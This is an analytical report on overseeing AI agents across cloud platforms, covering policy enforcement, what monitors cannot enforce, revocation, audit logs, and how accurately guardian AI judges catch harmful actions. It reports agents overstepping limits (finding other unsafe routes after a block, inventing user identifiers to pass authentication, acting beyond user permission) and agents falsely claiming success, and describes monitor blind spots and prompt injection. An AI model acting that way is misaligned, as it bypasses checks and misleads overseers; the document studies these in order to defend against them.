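One of their example policies scores an outgoing message by taking the sensitivity rating of the most sensitive data the agent has touched and dividing it by the maximum rating. If the maximum is 4 and the agent has read a payment history rated 3, a request to the translation service scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The same request scores 0 if the agent has read nothing sensitive. Ordinary access control usually considers only the agent and the type of action, so it would treat the two requests alike.

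To combine policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that an action violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2)(1 − π_3)…

If twenty policies each return a risk of 0.05, the combined risk is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64. An action could therefore be blocked even though no single policy gives much reason to block it. The formula also treats the risks as independent. If all twenty policies are responding to the same payment history, it counts one concern twenty times.

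The three authors say the scores currently indicate severity, so they are not yet probabilities either. All three are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company developing the system they use as an illustration. For 0.75 to mean a 75% chance, the system would need many recorded runs in which people had marked the violations. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

The shared state matters most for a company with several platforms. If an agent on AWS reads the payment history and passes a summary to an agent on Salesforce, the Salesforce agent's own path contains no sensitive file, so the decision point has to know what happened on AWS. Kyvvu's system updates its shared state with a short delay and, according to the paper describing it, may miss violations when many agents act at once. The delay between two clouds could be longer. If the Salesforce agent sends its message before the record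 from AWS arrives, the decision point will allow the message.

Storing every step would make these checks slow, so Kaptein and colleagues keep a summary, such as the highest sensitivity reached and whether a person has approved anything. The summary is quick to check but imprecise. After reading one payment history, the agent might be unable to send even a meeting invitation outside the EU. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which instead tracks the earlier events that each new event depends on, including events in other agents. This could allow the invitation if the system recorded the dependencies correctly.

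Blocking one action may also just lead the agent to try another. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports measurements in which models found other unsafe routes after a direct violation was blocked, and invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. According to the survey, runtime monitoring best combines practicality with demonstrated safety improvement, but its guarantees cover only the next step or few steps.

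Rules that depend on history are also hard to write. The test policy in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules, seven of them in the part that protects secrets, plus many lists of exceptions. *Tether* uses a language model to look for either a proof that the rules guarantee a particular safety property or a sequence of actions that violates it. A separate proof checker verifies the proofs, so the company doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning.

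### Rules that create duties

Some rules require something to happen after an action. For example, the insurer might let invoice-bot-2 send a file to a Swiss hospital if it tells the data protection officer within a day. Joshi and colleagues argue that Cedar, AWS's policy language, and Rego, a widely used open-source one, have no built-in way to express such a duty. A company would have to write a separate check that the notice was sent.

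AgenticRei uses deontic logic, the logic of what is allowed and required. Its policies can include permissions, prohibitions, obligations, and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. They can also specify which rules take priority. In one example, a payments agent is prohibited from making a high-value payment by itself. Approval from the treasury lifts the prohibition, but the agent must then report the payment to the US authorities within 15 days. A dispensation removes this obligation if the law exempts the recipient.

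This approach complements the path function. Kaptein and colleagues judge the next action by what came before it, while Joshi and colleagues focus on which rule takes precedence and what the agent must do afterwards. The hospital transfer needs both, because the decision may depend on which files the agent has read, and allowing the transfer creates a duty to notify someone.

The prototype intercepts an action, evaluates it and returns a verdict with any obligations. In preliminary measurements on one machine, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds, of which the policy engine took less than 1. Those times don't include the time needed to reach another cloud. The prototype checks whether a credential's issuer is named on a trusted list but doesn't yet verify the signature, so a forged credential could pass. The integration with A2A and the Microsoft Agent Framework was unfinished.

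AgenticRei can guarantee that an obligation is recorded, but not that anyone fulfils it. It attaches the obligation to the result the agent receives, sets a deadline and raises an alert if the deadline is missed, but by then the file is already in Switzerland.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

A more basic limit applies however well the insurer writes its policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches the steps of one run and halts the run before a violation. Such a monitor can't see what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances.

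Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Any violation of such a rule occurs within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, in which it halts any attempt to send.

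Most rules about what information a message reveals fall outside this limit. Suppose that when a customer is seriously ill, invoice-bot-2 sends a Swiss debt collector a gentle letter to forward, and otherwise it sends a stern one. Neither letter mentions health, but a collector who knows the pattern can work out who is ill. A monitor watching one run can't detect this leak, because the letter looks ordinary. Someone would have to compare it with the letter the agent would have sent if the customer had been healthy.

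A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that every complaint must eventually get an answer. However long a customer has waited, the answer could still come, so the monitor can never detect a violation.

Adding a three-day deadline creates such a moment, but the monitor still can't enforce the rule. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains why by separating actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can refuse logins for three minutes after a failed attempt because it controls the logins, but it can't force a delivery to happen within three minutes. If it halts the system, the deadline still passes.

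A rule may be enforceable on one platform but not on another. If AWS lets the insurer block outgoing messages, the insurer can enforce the rule "no message outside the EU after reading customer data" there. If another platform only reports messages after sending them, the insurer can detect a violation but not prevent it. The insurer could ban the agent on that platform from reading customer data at all, but this stricter rule would also stop work the original rule allows.

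Schneider shows that several monitors used together enforce all of their rules at once, so the insurer can divide a long policy among them. But each rule's monitor needs all the history that the rule depends on. If the agent reads the file on AWS and sends the message from Salesforce, neither platform's monitor observes both events unless the two share information.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that a monitor that can hold back or insert actions, as well as halt a program, can enforce some rules beyond safety properties. For example, a rule might require that a log entry follow every transfer. A monitor that can only halt the agent would have to stop it at the transfer, since the agent might never write the entry. A monitor that can also hold back actions can delay the transfer until the agent writes the entry, then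 release both. But it still sees only one run, so it can't detect what the choice of letter reveals.

Many useful rules fit within Schneider's limit. *VIGIL* (2026) expresses three common kinds as safety properties: requiring a particular check before an action, requiring a duty to be fulfilled before a release, and barring certain data from flowing to certain places. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the limit to AI agents and concludes that their guardrails can't enforce rules about purpose that depend on comparing runs. The insurer can therefore enforce a ban on sending recorded customer data abroad much more fully than a ban on revealing anything about its customers.

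### From an approved goal to an unapproved action

Monitors also need to know what someone has authorised an agent to do. An instruction to collect overdue premiums does not settle whether invoice-bot-2 may offer a discount. If a customer has moved, the agent might also buy her new address from a data broker, which perhaps nobody thought to approve or forbid.

Montenegro argues that better monitoring can't fix this. Existing tools can record an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so the insurer may be able to find out why invoice-bot-2 bought the address. But the insurer has no record of anyone deciding whether the agent could buy addresses, so it can't check the purchase against that decision. The agent's explanation shows how it connected the purchase to its goal, but doesn't show that anyone permitted it.

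The gap is small for many of today's agents, which Montenegro says follow largely predictable steps that their designers can approve in advance. The gap widens when the same instruction can lead to different actions depending on what the agent encounters.

A narrower grant helps. The accounts department could authorise two reminders per customer, sent to the address on the policy, with a choice of three payment plans. Montenegro thinks a precise goal and a complete log would allow someone to judge afterwards whether each action was within scope. A checkpoint could even refuse a third reminder before it goes out, because the limit is a number. An instruction to "treat customers fairly" would still require judgement, usually after the event.

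Narrowing the agent's permissions further eventually removes the reason for using an agent. If the department lists every permitted action, it has nearly written an ordinary program. If it requires approval for any action not on the list, employees may receive so many requests that they stop reading them. A reasonable compromise is to define payments, disclosures and other serious actions tightly while leaving the agent free to choose the wording of a letter.

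These limits also tend to loosen. Joshi and colleagues describe financial companies that gradually relax the approval requirements of a cautious pilot until the agent has far more authority than anyone meant to give it. They propose putting the limit in the policy itself, so that someone has to authorise any increase and the change is recorded.

### What it takes to stop an agent

If the insurer discovers that invoice-bot-2 is leaking data, it has to revoke the agent's AWS role, its Microsoft account and any Salesforce access, probably through three separate systems.

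Revoking an account may not cancel the tokens already issued to it. Suppose an agent's account is revoked at 10:00, but the mail system accepts tokens until they expire, without checking for revocation. A one-hour token issued at 9:55 would work until 10:55, and at 200 emails an hour the agent could send about 183 more. A five-minute token issued at 9:58 would expire at 10:03 and allow about 10. But short-lived tokens need frequent renewal, so an outage at the service that issues them would soon stop every agent.

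Tallam gives every permission an expiry time, so a long task depends on repeated renewals, each of which leaves a record. When one agent passes a permission to another, the copy can expire earlier than the original but never later. If invoice-bot-2's permission to read accounts ends at 10:03, a helper that received a copy also loses access by then, even if the insurer doesn't know the helper exists.

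This works only if every platform checks the whole chain of delegation. According to Tallam, the usual OAuth method for exchanging tokens doesn't preserve the full chain, and an agent could receive more access than an intermediary in the chain had. A helper on another cloud might also have its own account, which would stay active after invoice-bot-2's account was revoked.

The order of the steps matters too. The insurer should first prevent the agent from renewing its tokens or starting helpers, then stop the helpers already running and clear any queued outgoing messages. If it stops only the main agent, a helper might start a replacement. If an outside firm's agent has already received a request, the insurer can only ask the firm to cancel it.

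Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Tallam sorts actions into those that a company can reverse, partly reverse, or not reverse. A workflow can leave an irreversible step, such as sending an email, until last, after all the checks have finished. Tallam accepts that there is no general method for limiting irreversible harm.

Even reversible actions become difficult to undo when other agents act on their results. Suppose invoice-bot-2 wrongly marks a customer's car insurance as unpaid, and an agent on Salesforce then cancels it. Correcting the payment record doesn't restore the insurance. The company has to find every action that relied on the mistake, and some of those may have been correct for other reasons.

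### Joining the records

To trace the cancellation, the insurer needs a single history of what happened on AWS and Salesforce. In Tallam's design, each decision produces a signed record listing the agent, the chain of people and agents that gave it authority, the rules that applied, the verdict, and what each control did. Identifiers link each record to earlier and later ones.

Each record also contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so deleting a record from the middle breaks the chain, but deleting the newest one does not. In 2,000 trials that each deleted a random record, the chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions. Adding a periodic signed statement of which record was the newest raised the detection rate to 100%.

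The records can also be useful when some are missing. Tallam's software used partial sets of records from 1,000 simulated workflows to work out which actions might have taken place. Its answer always included everything that had happened, and extra records never added new possibilities. An investigator could therefore rule out some actions without seeing every log, provided the software treated a missing record as unknown rather than as proof that nothing happened.

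These tests covered records in a single, consistent system. Tallam leaves open how to keep a record across clouds, which is harder because AWS and Salesforce would each have their own chain, and the insurer couldn't tell from one chain that the end of the other was missing. The insurer could keep its own copy of the latest fingerprint from each platform. It could then detect whether older records were later deleted, but not whether records added since the last copy were lost.

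The platforms may also keep records for different periods. If one deletes its logs after 90 days and the other after a year, investigators looking into an incident six months later will have only the second platform's logs. Legitimate deletion can look like tampering unless the platform keeps enough of the chain to prove what it removed. An outside firm may refuse to share any of its records.

The shared reference that links the records also has to stay the same through every handover. If Salesforce replaces AWS's identifier with its own, the investigator may have to match entries by time, which is unreliable when a hundred copies of invoice-bot-2 are running. Forrester says that OpenTelemetry, the main open standard for this kind of monitoring data, has experimental conventions for recording what an agent did, but not yet for recording which business policy applied. AgenticRei's log identifies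 the version of the policy in force but leaves out some of the facts behind each request, so an auditor can't fully reproduce the decision.

Collecting everything in one place may even break the rule the insurer is trying to enforce. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an audit trail contains the sensitive data it is meant to protect. If the insurer copies its European logs to a monitoring service in the United States, it sends customer data out of the EU. Kaptein and colleagues suggest storing the contents of each step separately from the information about decisions. The insurer could then keep the contents in Europe and collect only the verdicts, times and identifiers in one place, after checking that the identifiers don't include customers' names.

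## How far can an AI guardian's judgement be trusted?

Suppose invoice-bot-2 prepares a payment reminder for a customer who wrote yesterday to say that her husband had died. The address and amount are correct and no data leaves the EU, so the insurer's rules all allow the email. A guardian agent would have to use judgement to stop it. An agent that uses judgement can miss a harmful action or raise a false alarm about a harmless one.

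### Rules, statistics and language models

The Market Guide puts fixed rules first, then statistical monitoring, then a language model, which is also their order from fastest to slowest. Tallam's rules took millionths of a second per decision. In a test in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a small statistical program took about a thousandth of a second and a language model took about four seconds.

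Rules can pass a call that is well formed but wrong, as with the inflated hotel bill. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor without a language model on 374 runs containing a tool call with a valid format but corrupted contents. The monitor raised an alarm in 3.2% of those runs and in 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without the corruption, so its alarms did not help distinguish corrupted runs from clean ones.

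Stricter checks can cause many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which formal monitors caught most attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

Statistical monitoring looks for behaviour that is unusual or that tends to end badly. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that learns how an agent typically moves from one state to another, then estimates the probability that the current run will stay safe. The monitor intervenes if that probability falls below a user-set threshold. In November, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced a feature that learns the normal behaviour of each agent and of the person who runs it, and flags departures even when the agent breaks no rule. Such a feature might flag invoice-bot-2 at the end of every quarter, when it legitimately sends ten times its usual number of emails. It would also have no baseline for a new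 agent, and would treat misbehaviour as normal if the agent had misbehaved from the start.

A language model can compare the bereaved customer's letter with the reminder. *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)* gives reasons for going straight to a language model, including ambiguity and the likelihood that a case will need closer scrutiny anyway, and both apply to her case. But skipping a rule that runs in millionths of a second saves almost no time. For a change of bank details, the insurer would do better to run the rule as well and require both checks to pass. In 2025, Gartner described guardians as using both AI-based and deterministic evaluations.

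The most expensive method isn't always the most accurate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested how well different systems could find runs in which an agent had claimed success but failed. Each system flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs for people to review. A statistical program caught 72% of the false claims, while the strongest language-model judge caught 13%, only slightly more than the roughly 10% expected from a random selection. However, half of the runs the statistical program flagged were false alarms.

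*NEXUS* (2026) compared how well a fast monitor and the language model GPT-4o detected dangerous actions in 200 test cases. On a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms, GPT-4o reached 0.956 and the monitor 0.881. GPT-4o took about 1,200 milliseconds per case and the monitor 0.2. Both were much worse at choosing the right intervention, with GPT-4o correct in 55.5% of cases and the monitor in 43.5%. A guardian may therefore recognise a dangerous action but respond wrongly.

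### Four results for one AI judge

Some of the most detailed public figures concern auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which an AI judge approves commands in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules first allow actions that can do little lasting damage, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. Everything else goes to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gives a quick yes or no under instructions to err towards blocking. If the answer is no, the model considers the action again, reasoning step by step.

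Anthropic tested the judge on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test of 253 actions. Its tasks had deliberately unclear limits, in which an agent had permission to act on one target but not on a similar one beside it. Another model, Claude Opus, labelled the actions that exceeded the agent's permission, and people verified the labels.

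| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, quick check only | 6.6% of 52 real actions; 1.8% of 1,000 artificial leaks | 8.5% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic's tests, both checks | 17% of 52 real actions; 5.7% of 1,000 artificial leaks | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Stress test, all actions | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Stress test, only actions that reached the model | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |

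Adding the second check cut false alarms to about a twentieth of their previous level but roughly tripled misses. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The gap Montenegro describes between an approved goal and an unapproved action thus affects the guardian as well as the agent. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

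The stress test deliberately used borderline cases, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, but it does suggest that a judge's accuracy can fall sharply when permission is unclear. The counts that BestHub reports also imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the model, because the fixed rules had already let them through. Rules applied before the model can therefore cause misses that improving the model wouldn't fix.

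An AI judge that makes mistakes may still catch more dangerous commands than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for approval. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the AI judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

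Anthropic also had the start-up Apollo Research test the judge with artificial attacks. The judge missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. All the favourable figures come from tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned. They also concern software development, so the insurer would need its own tests before trusting a similar judge with letters to customers.

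### An advertised 99%

Security vendors' advertised figures are harder to use. On its *Falcon Guardian* product page, CrowdStrike claims 99% "detection efficacy of prompt attacks" with a delay of 100 milliseconds or less. A footnote attributes both numbers to internal benchmark testing. The page doesn't state the number or type of attacks, the makeup of the test set, the false-alarm rate, or whether the delay is an average.

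The page also doesn't define efficacy. If it means the share of attacks caught, a product that flagged everything would score 100%. If it means the share of verdicts that were correct, a product that flagged nothing could score 99.99% where only one request in 10,000 was an attack. The figure applies only to attacks made through prompts, so it wouldn't cover an agent that overreached without an attacker. In late November 2026, CrowdStrike's *Falcon Guardian* page for the US gave neither number and still listed the behavioural baselines as "coming soon".

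### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a large company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its guardian catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

100 × 0.99 = 99 true alarms

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At two minutes each, reviewing each day's 10,098 alarms would take about 337 hours, which is a full day's work for 42 people. With so many false alarms, the reviewers would probably start to dismiss alarms.

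Improving the detection rate hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. Catching every harmful action would add one true alarm, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 5,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the guardian could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 10,000.

Filtering by rules helps by reducing the number of harmless actions that the guardian has to judge. Suppose rules clear 950,000 routine actions, such as looking up a policy, and mistakenly clear two harmful ones among them. The guardian now judges 50,000 actions, of which 98 are harmful:

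98 × 0.99 ≈ 97 true alarms

49,902 × 0.01 ≈ 499 false alarms

Reviewing these 596 alarms takes about 20 hours a day, and one in six is real. The company has saved more than 300 hours but missed two real alarms.

That result is optimistic, because simple rules couldn't settle the remaining actions, and the guardian will probably make more mistakes on them. If it wrongly flags 5% of them, there are about 2,500 false alarms and the review takes 86 hours. The rules may also clear more than two harmful actions. In the stress test of auto mode, they let through 51 of 142, or 36%. At that rate, 36 of the company's 100 harmful actions would never reach the guardian, so even a perfect guardian could catch only 64.

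A second, slower check by a language model also reduces the alarms. At the rates Anthropic measured on its real examples, the quick check alone would flag about 85,000 harmless actions a day, and both checks together would flag about 4,000. Human review would then take about 136 hours, and 17 harmful actions would get through.

A person doesn't have to look at every alarm. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job, so a false alarm may require only one more attempt. But a blocked agent may also look for another harmful route. Anthropic limits this risk by stopping the agent and calling in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The insurer could let its agents reword a blocked letter and try again, but send every blocked payment straight to a person.

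### Whether a guardian shares its agent's blind spots

A guardian's overall error rate doesn't show how often it fails on the same inputs as the agent. Suppose 10% of doctored customer replies would mislead invoice-bot-2, and 10% would mislead its guardian. If the two fail independently, 1% of the replies mislead both. If half of the replies that mislead the agent also mislead the guardian, 5% mislead both. Testing the guardian alone would show a 10% error rate in either case.

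Two studies from 2025 measured how far the errors of language models overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if their errors were unrelated. Two models that each get 90% of ten-option questions right would agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.81) ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than expected from their accuracy, and higher values mean they tend to make the same mistakes. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

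Goel and colleagues then had nine models act as judges, marking other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

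They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. If that continues, agents and guardians could both improve while the mistakes they still make overlap more.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached much the same conclusion at about the same time with a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

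On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an underlying architecture raised it by about 8. A guardian from the agent's own model family is therefore more likely to share its errors. But most of the agreement remained even when the models came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that had no publicly stated link but chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

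Neither study tested guardians. Exam questions measure what a model knows, whereas a guardian judges whether someone would approve of an action. Goel and colleagues also note that they found a correlation, so they can't say that similarity causes the generous marks. These results are a reason to measure shared errors, but don't show how large the problem would be for invoice-bot-2.

An agent's mistake may also come from what it has read, and a guardian that reads something else can avoid it. Anthropic's judge belongs to the same model family as the agent it supervises, but it sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the judge. It also removes tool results, because hostile instructions are most likely to be there. In Anthropic's tests, the judge did worse when both were put back.

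A guardian built this way would never see the doctored customer reply. It would see that the accounts department asked for reminders and that invoice-bot-2 is trying to send one customer's statement to an unfamiliar address. But it also couldn't see a genuine letter announcing a change of address, so it might block a legitimate update. Nor would it help with the bereaved customer, because it couldn't read her letter.

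In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios of this kind ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. But even without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the judge had almost nothing to catch. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the judge would do when an agent has already been misled, and it doesn't settle the worry about using one model family for both jobs.

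Kim and colleagues advise checking each pairing of judge and model against known correct answers. The insurer could collect 200 mistakes that invoice-bot-2 has made, give them to several candidate guardians and choose the one that catches the most. A model from another developer would be a sensible candidate, but if it were much weaker, it could catch fewer mistakes than a model from the same family as invoice-bot-2's.

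### The five controls on a guardian

A guardian can itself be attacked, misconfigured or simply wrong. IT Brew quotes the Market Guide's warning that without independent safeguards, guardians "could inadvertently introduce new errors, vulnerabilities, or compliance challenges". The Guide recommends five controls, which the wiki explains in *Guardian Agent Metagovernance (Guards for the Guardians)*. For the insurer, they might work like this:

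- Access control gives the guardian its own identity and only the permissions it currently needs. If it borrowed the accounts clerk's login, the logs wouldn't distinguish its actions from hers.
- Filtering screens what the guardian reads, because a hidden instruction in a customer's reply could mislead the guardian too. It also checks what the guardian sends out.
- Limits on execution restrict the guardian to listed functions, at a limited rate, with a way to reverse what it does. It might be able to pause ten agents an hour and delete none.
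- Continuous monitoring tracks how often the guardian intervenes. A sudden rise could mean that someone is attacking the agents or that the guardian is faulty.
- Permanent, time-stamped logs record every decision and the reasons for it, so that an investigator can later decide whether a block was justified.

According to the wiki, a company should also regularly review a sample of the guardian's blocks, because the guardian could gradually become too strict without anyone noticing. Employees whose agents keep getting blocked might start running unregistered ones, and a wrong block can leave someone liable for the loss it causes.

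### One system with access to everything

These controls matter more as the guardian gains access to more systems. In a second announcement in November, CrowdStrike (2026) promoted a single sensor that combines checks inside agents, on their network traffic and on employees' machines. The company calls this an architectural advantage. The claim is reasonable, because a system with checks both inside the agent and on the machine can compare the agent's instruction with the files it opens and detect a mismatch.

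The same breadth makes a fault or a theft more serious. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A guardian that covers every platform would also hold credentials for each of them and read much of what agents send each other. For the insurer, that could include medical details from claims. An attacker who took over the guardian could read this material, switch off its checks, or stop every agent at once.

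The insurer can reduce the danger by splitting the guardian's powers between separate components. The component that reads customers' letters doesn't need the power to stop anything, and the component that stops agents needs only a short verdict from the first. Neither needs to be able to send email or make payments. If the guardian can only reduce an agent's permissions, an attacker who controls it can't use it to pay a supplier, but could still cause an outage or let another attack through. Splitting the system loses some of the context that makes a combined sensor useful, and creates more connections to secure.

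### Whether the supervision ever ends

If a guardian needs supervision, so does whatever supervises it. Access control and execution limits can stop this regress for one type of harm, because they are fixed and conventional software enforces them. A guardian without permission to delete agents can't delete them, however badly it judges a case. Someone still has to set those limits correctly, but people can inspect a short list of permissions much more thoroughly than they can inspect a language model.

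Filtering hostile text mostly shifts the problem to the filter, which can have blind spots of its own if it uses a model to recognise that text. Monitoring and logs depend on the judgement of whoever reads them. They also reveal wrongful blocks more easily than missed harmful actions, because a wrongful block usually produces a complaint and a log entry to examine, whereas a missed harmful action looks like any of the many other approvals.

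The wiki's solution is to put a small guardian with a very narrow job at the top of the chain and have people audit it on a fixed schedule. The wiki adds that Gartner doesn't say who is responsible when a company's guardians come from several vendors.

People therefore still make the final check, but how well they do it depends on what the company asks of them. IT-Online reports that Gartner set out four levels of agent autonomy in May 2026. At the first two levels, agents only read data or make recommendations, and people carry out any action. At the third, a person approves each action. At the fourth, agents act alone within limits, and people review exceptions, logs and overall results. Gartner warns that approvals at the third level can get worse when people are rushed or tired, and can give a false sense of safety. This is consistent with the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught.

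People seem to review decisions more carefully when there are fewer, larger ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of the commands. Plans may contain more to object to, so the gap doesn't prove that users read them more carefully. It still suggests that the accounts department should approve invoice-bot-2's monthly plan and any unusual payment rather than every email.

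CrowdStrike also leaves some decisions to people. Its own security agents pause before using a sensitive tool, and an analyst can approve the action, reject it with a reason or inspect the steps that led to it. CrowdStrike says an authorised administrator has to trigger its new "kill switch" for customers' agents. That keeps a faulty guardian from shutting everything down by itself, but it also lets a harmful agent run until the administrator responds.

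The people at the end of the chain still need a way to find what the guardian misses. Checking a random sample of approved actions wouldn't work. In the example with a million actions a day, a guardian that catches 99% of harmful actions misses one a day, and a sample of 1,000 of that day's approved actions has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of including it.

The insurer could instead plant harmless test cases that look like harmful actions, such as a statement addressed to a fictitious customer's old flat. If the guardian catches all 300 of them, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the guardian misses fewer than 1% of actions of that type. The result applies only to the types of action that someone thought to include, and it is no longer valid once the supplier updates the guardian's model.

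## Who would pay for a neutral layer, and would it stay neutral?

The insurer would probably have to pay for a neutral layer itself, since Microsoft, AWS and Salesforce have little reason to fund something that makes their customers easier to lose. It may already be paying Microsoft for similar work. At $15 per user per month, Agent 365 would cost an insurer with 2,000 employees $360,000 a year:

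2,000 × $15 × 12 = $360,000

IT Brew reports that companies spend less than 1% of their agentic AI budgets on guardian agents, and that Gartner expects that share to reach 5% to 7% by 2028. If the insurer spends $5 million a year on agents, 7% is $350,000, which wouldn't quite cover Microsoft's licences. A neutral supplier would have to persuade the insurer to spend well above Gartner's range, or to drop something it buys from Microsoft. If the insurer gets Agent 365 as part of a larger Microsoft licence, dropping it might save nothing, which would make the insurer even harder to persuade.

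### What Gartner's forecasts count

Gartner's forecasts suggest a large market is coming, but they measure different things. The first row below comes from Gartner's June 2025 release, the next two from the wiki's summary, *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, and the last from an August 2026 Gartner release.

| Published | Forecast | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | At least 10–15% of agentic AI markets by 2030 | AI that reviews, monitors or protects, including assistants that help people check content |
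| February 2026 | At least 6% of the agentic AI market by 2030, or more than $3 billion a year | Products with all three mandatory capabilities |
| February 2026 | 5–7% of companies' agentic AI spending by 2028 | The same products |
| August 2026 | Almost $7.7 billion in 2028 | Everything sold to secure AI, whether or not it supervises agents |

Gartner's figure for 2030 fell by half within eight months, but its expectations may not have changed. Both figures are minimums, so a share of 12% would satisfy both. The definition also became narrower in between, which would have lowered the number even if Gartner's expectations had stayed the same.

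The $3 billion figure depends on another firm's forecast. MarketsandMarkets expects the whole market for AI agents to reach $52.62 billion in 2030, and 6% of that is about $3.16 billion. The 2025 release gives no total for the market, so its 10% to 15% can't be converted to dollars and compared with the $3 billion.

AgilePoint advertises a guardian market "growing at 46%" a year, which matches MarketsandMarkets' growth rate for AI agents as a whole. That rate is too low for guardians if their share is to rise from under 1% to 6%, because spending on them would have to more than double every year.

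None of these forecasts separates independent guardians from those that platform vendors sell, so the totals could include the insurer's payments to Microsoft. The August release comes closest, with figures for the two segments that most resemble a neutral layer, AI governance platforms and AI gateways. Gartner expects spending on the two to rise from $526 million in 2026 to $891 million in 2027, and expects major vendors to keep their lead in both.

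According to the wiki, however, Gartner also expects independent guardians to eventually overtake platform-embedded ones in capability and market share. Both predictions could come true if the leading sellers of gateways are companies that don't run agent platforms. Even then, a start-up with a neutral gateway would compete with much larger firms.

### Why platforms share protocols and keep registries

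In his June paper for Futurum Group, Montenegro argues that platform vendors are unlikely ever to agree on a single layer for controlling agents. They adopted MCP and A2A because a common way of communicating makes every vendor's agents more useful without driving away any vendor's customers. Registries, however, make it harder for customers to switch vendors. Once the insurer keeps its agents' records, approval rules and logs with AWS, it would have to rebuild all of them to move to Google. AWS therefore has an incentive to own the registry rather than rely on a competitor's.

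The spread of MCP and A2A fits this argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that control standards are newer. The two control specifications that share the acronym ACS were only weeks old when Montenegro wrote.

He treats their arrival within a week of each other as his clearest evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. Zenity, which started one of them, has no agent platform to protect. Microsoft has one, but it published its specification openly and supplied adapters for other companies' frameworks. Two groups duplicated work, which also happens where nobody is trying to keep customers.

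Montenegro argues that a platform gives up something valuable when it lets outside software decide whether a tool call goes ahead. He is answering the objection that a control specification only defines how software requests and receives such a verdict, so it is a communication format and should spread as MCP did. But a platform might also gain from supporting outside verdicts. A bank that refuses to buy agents it can't block might buy them from the first vendor to offer this support.

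The fairer test he proposes is whether the major agent frameworks build in support for the Agent Control Standard within 12 months. In June 2026, LangGraph, AutoGen and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK had no built-in support for it. If customers still have to attach and maintain their own adapters in mid-2027, his argument will look much stronger.

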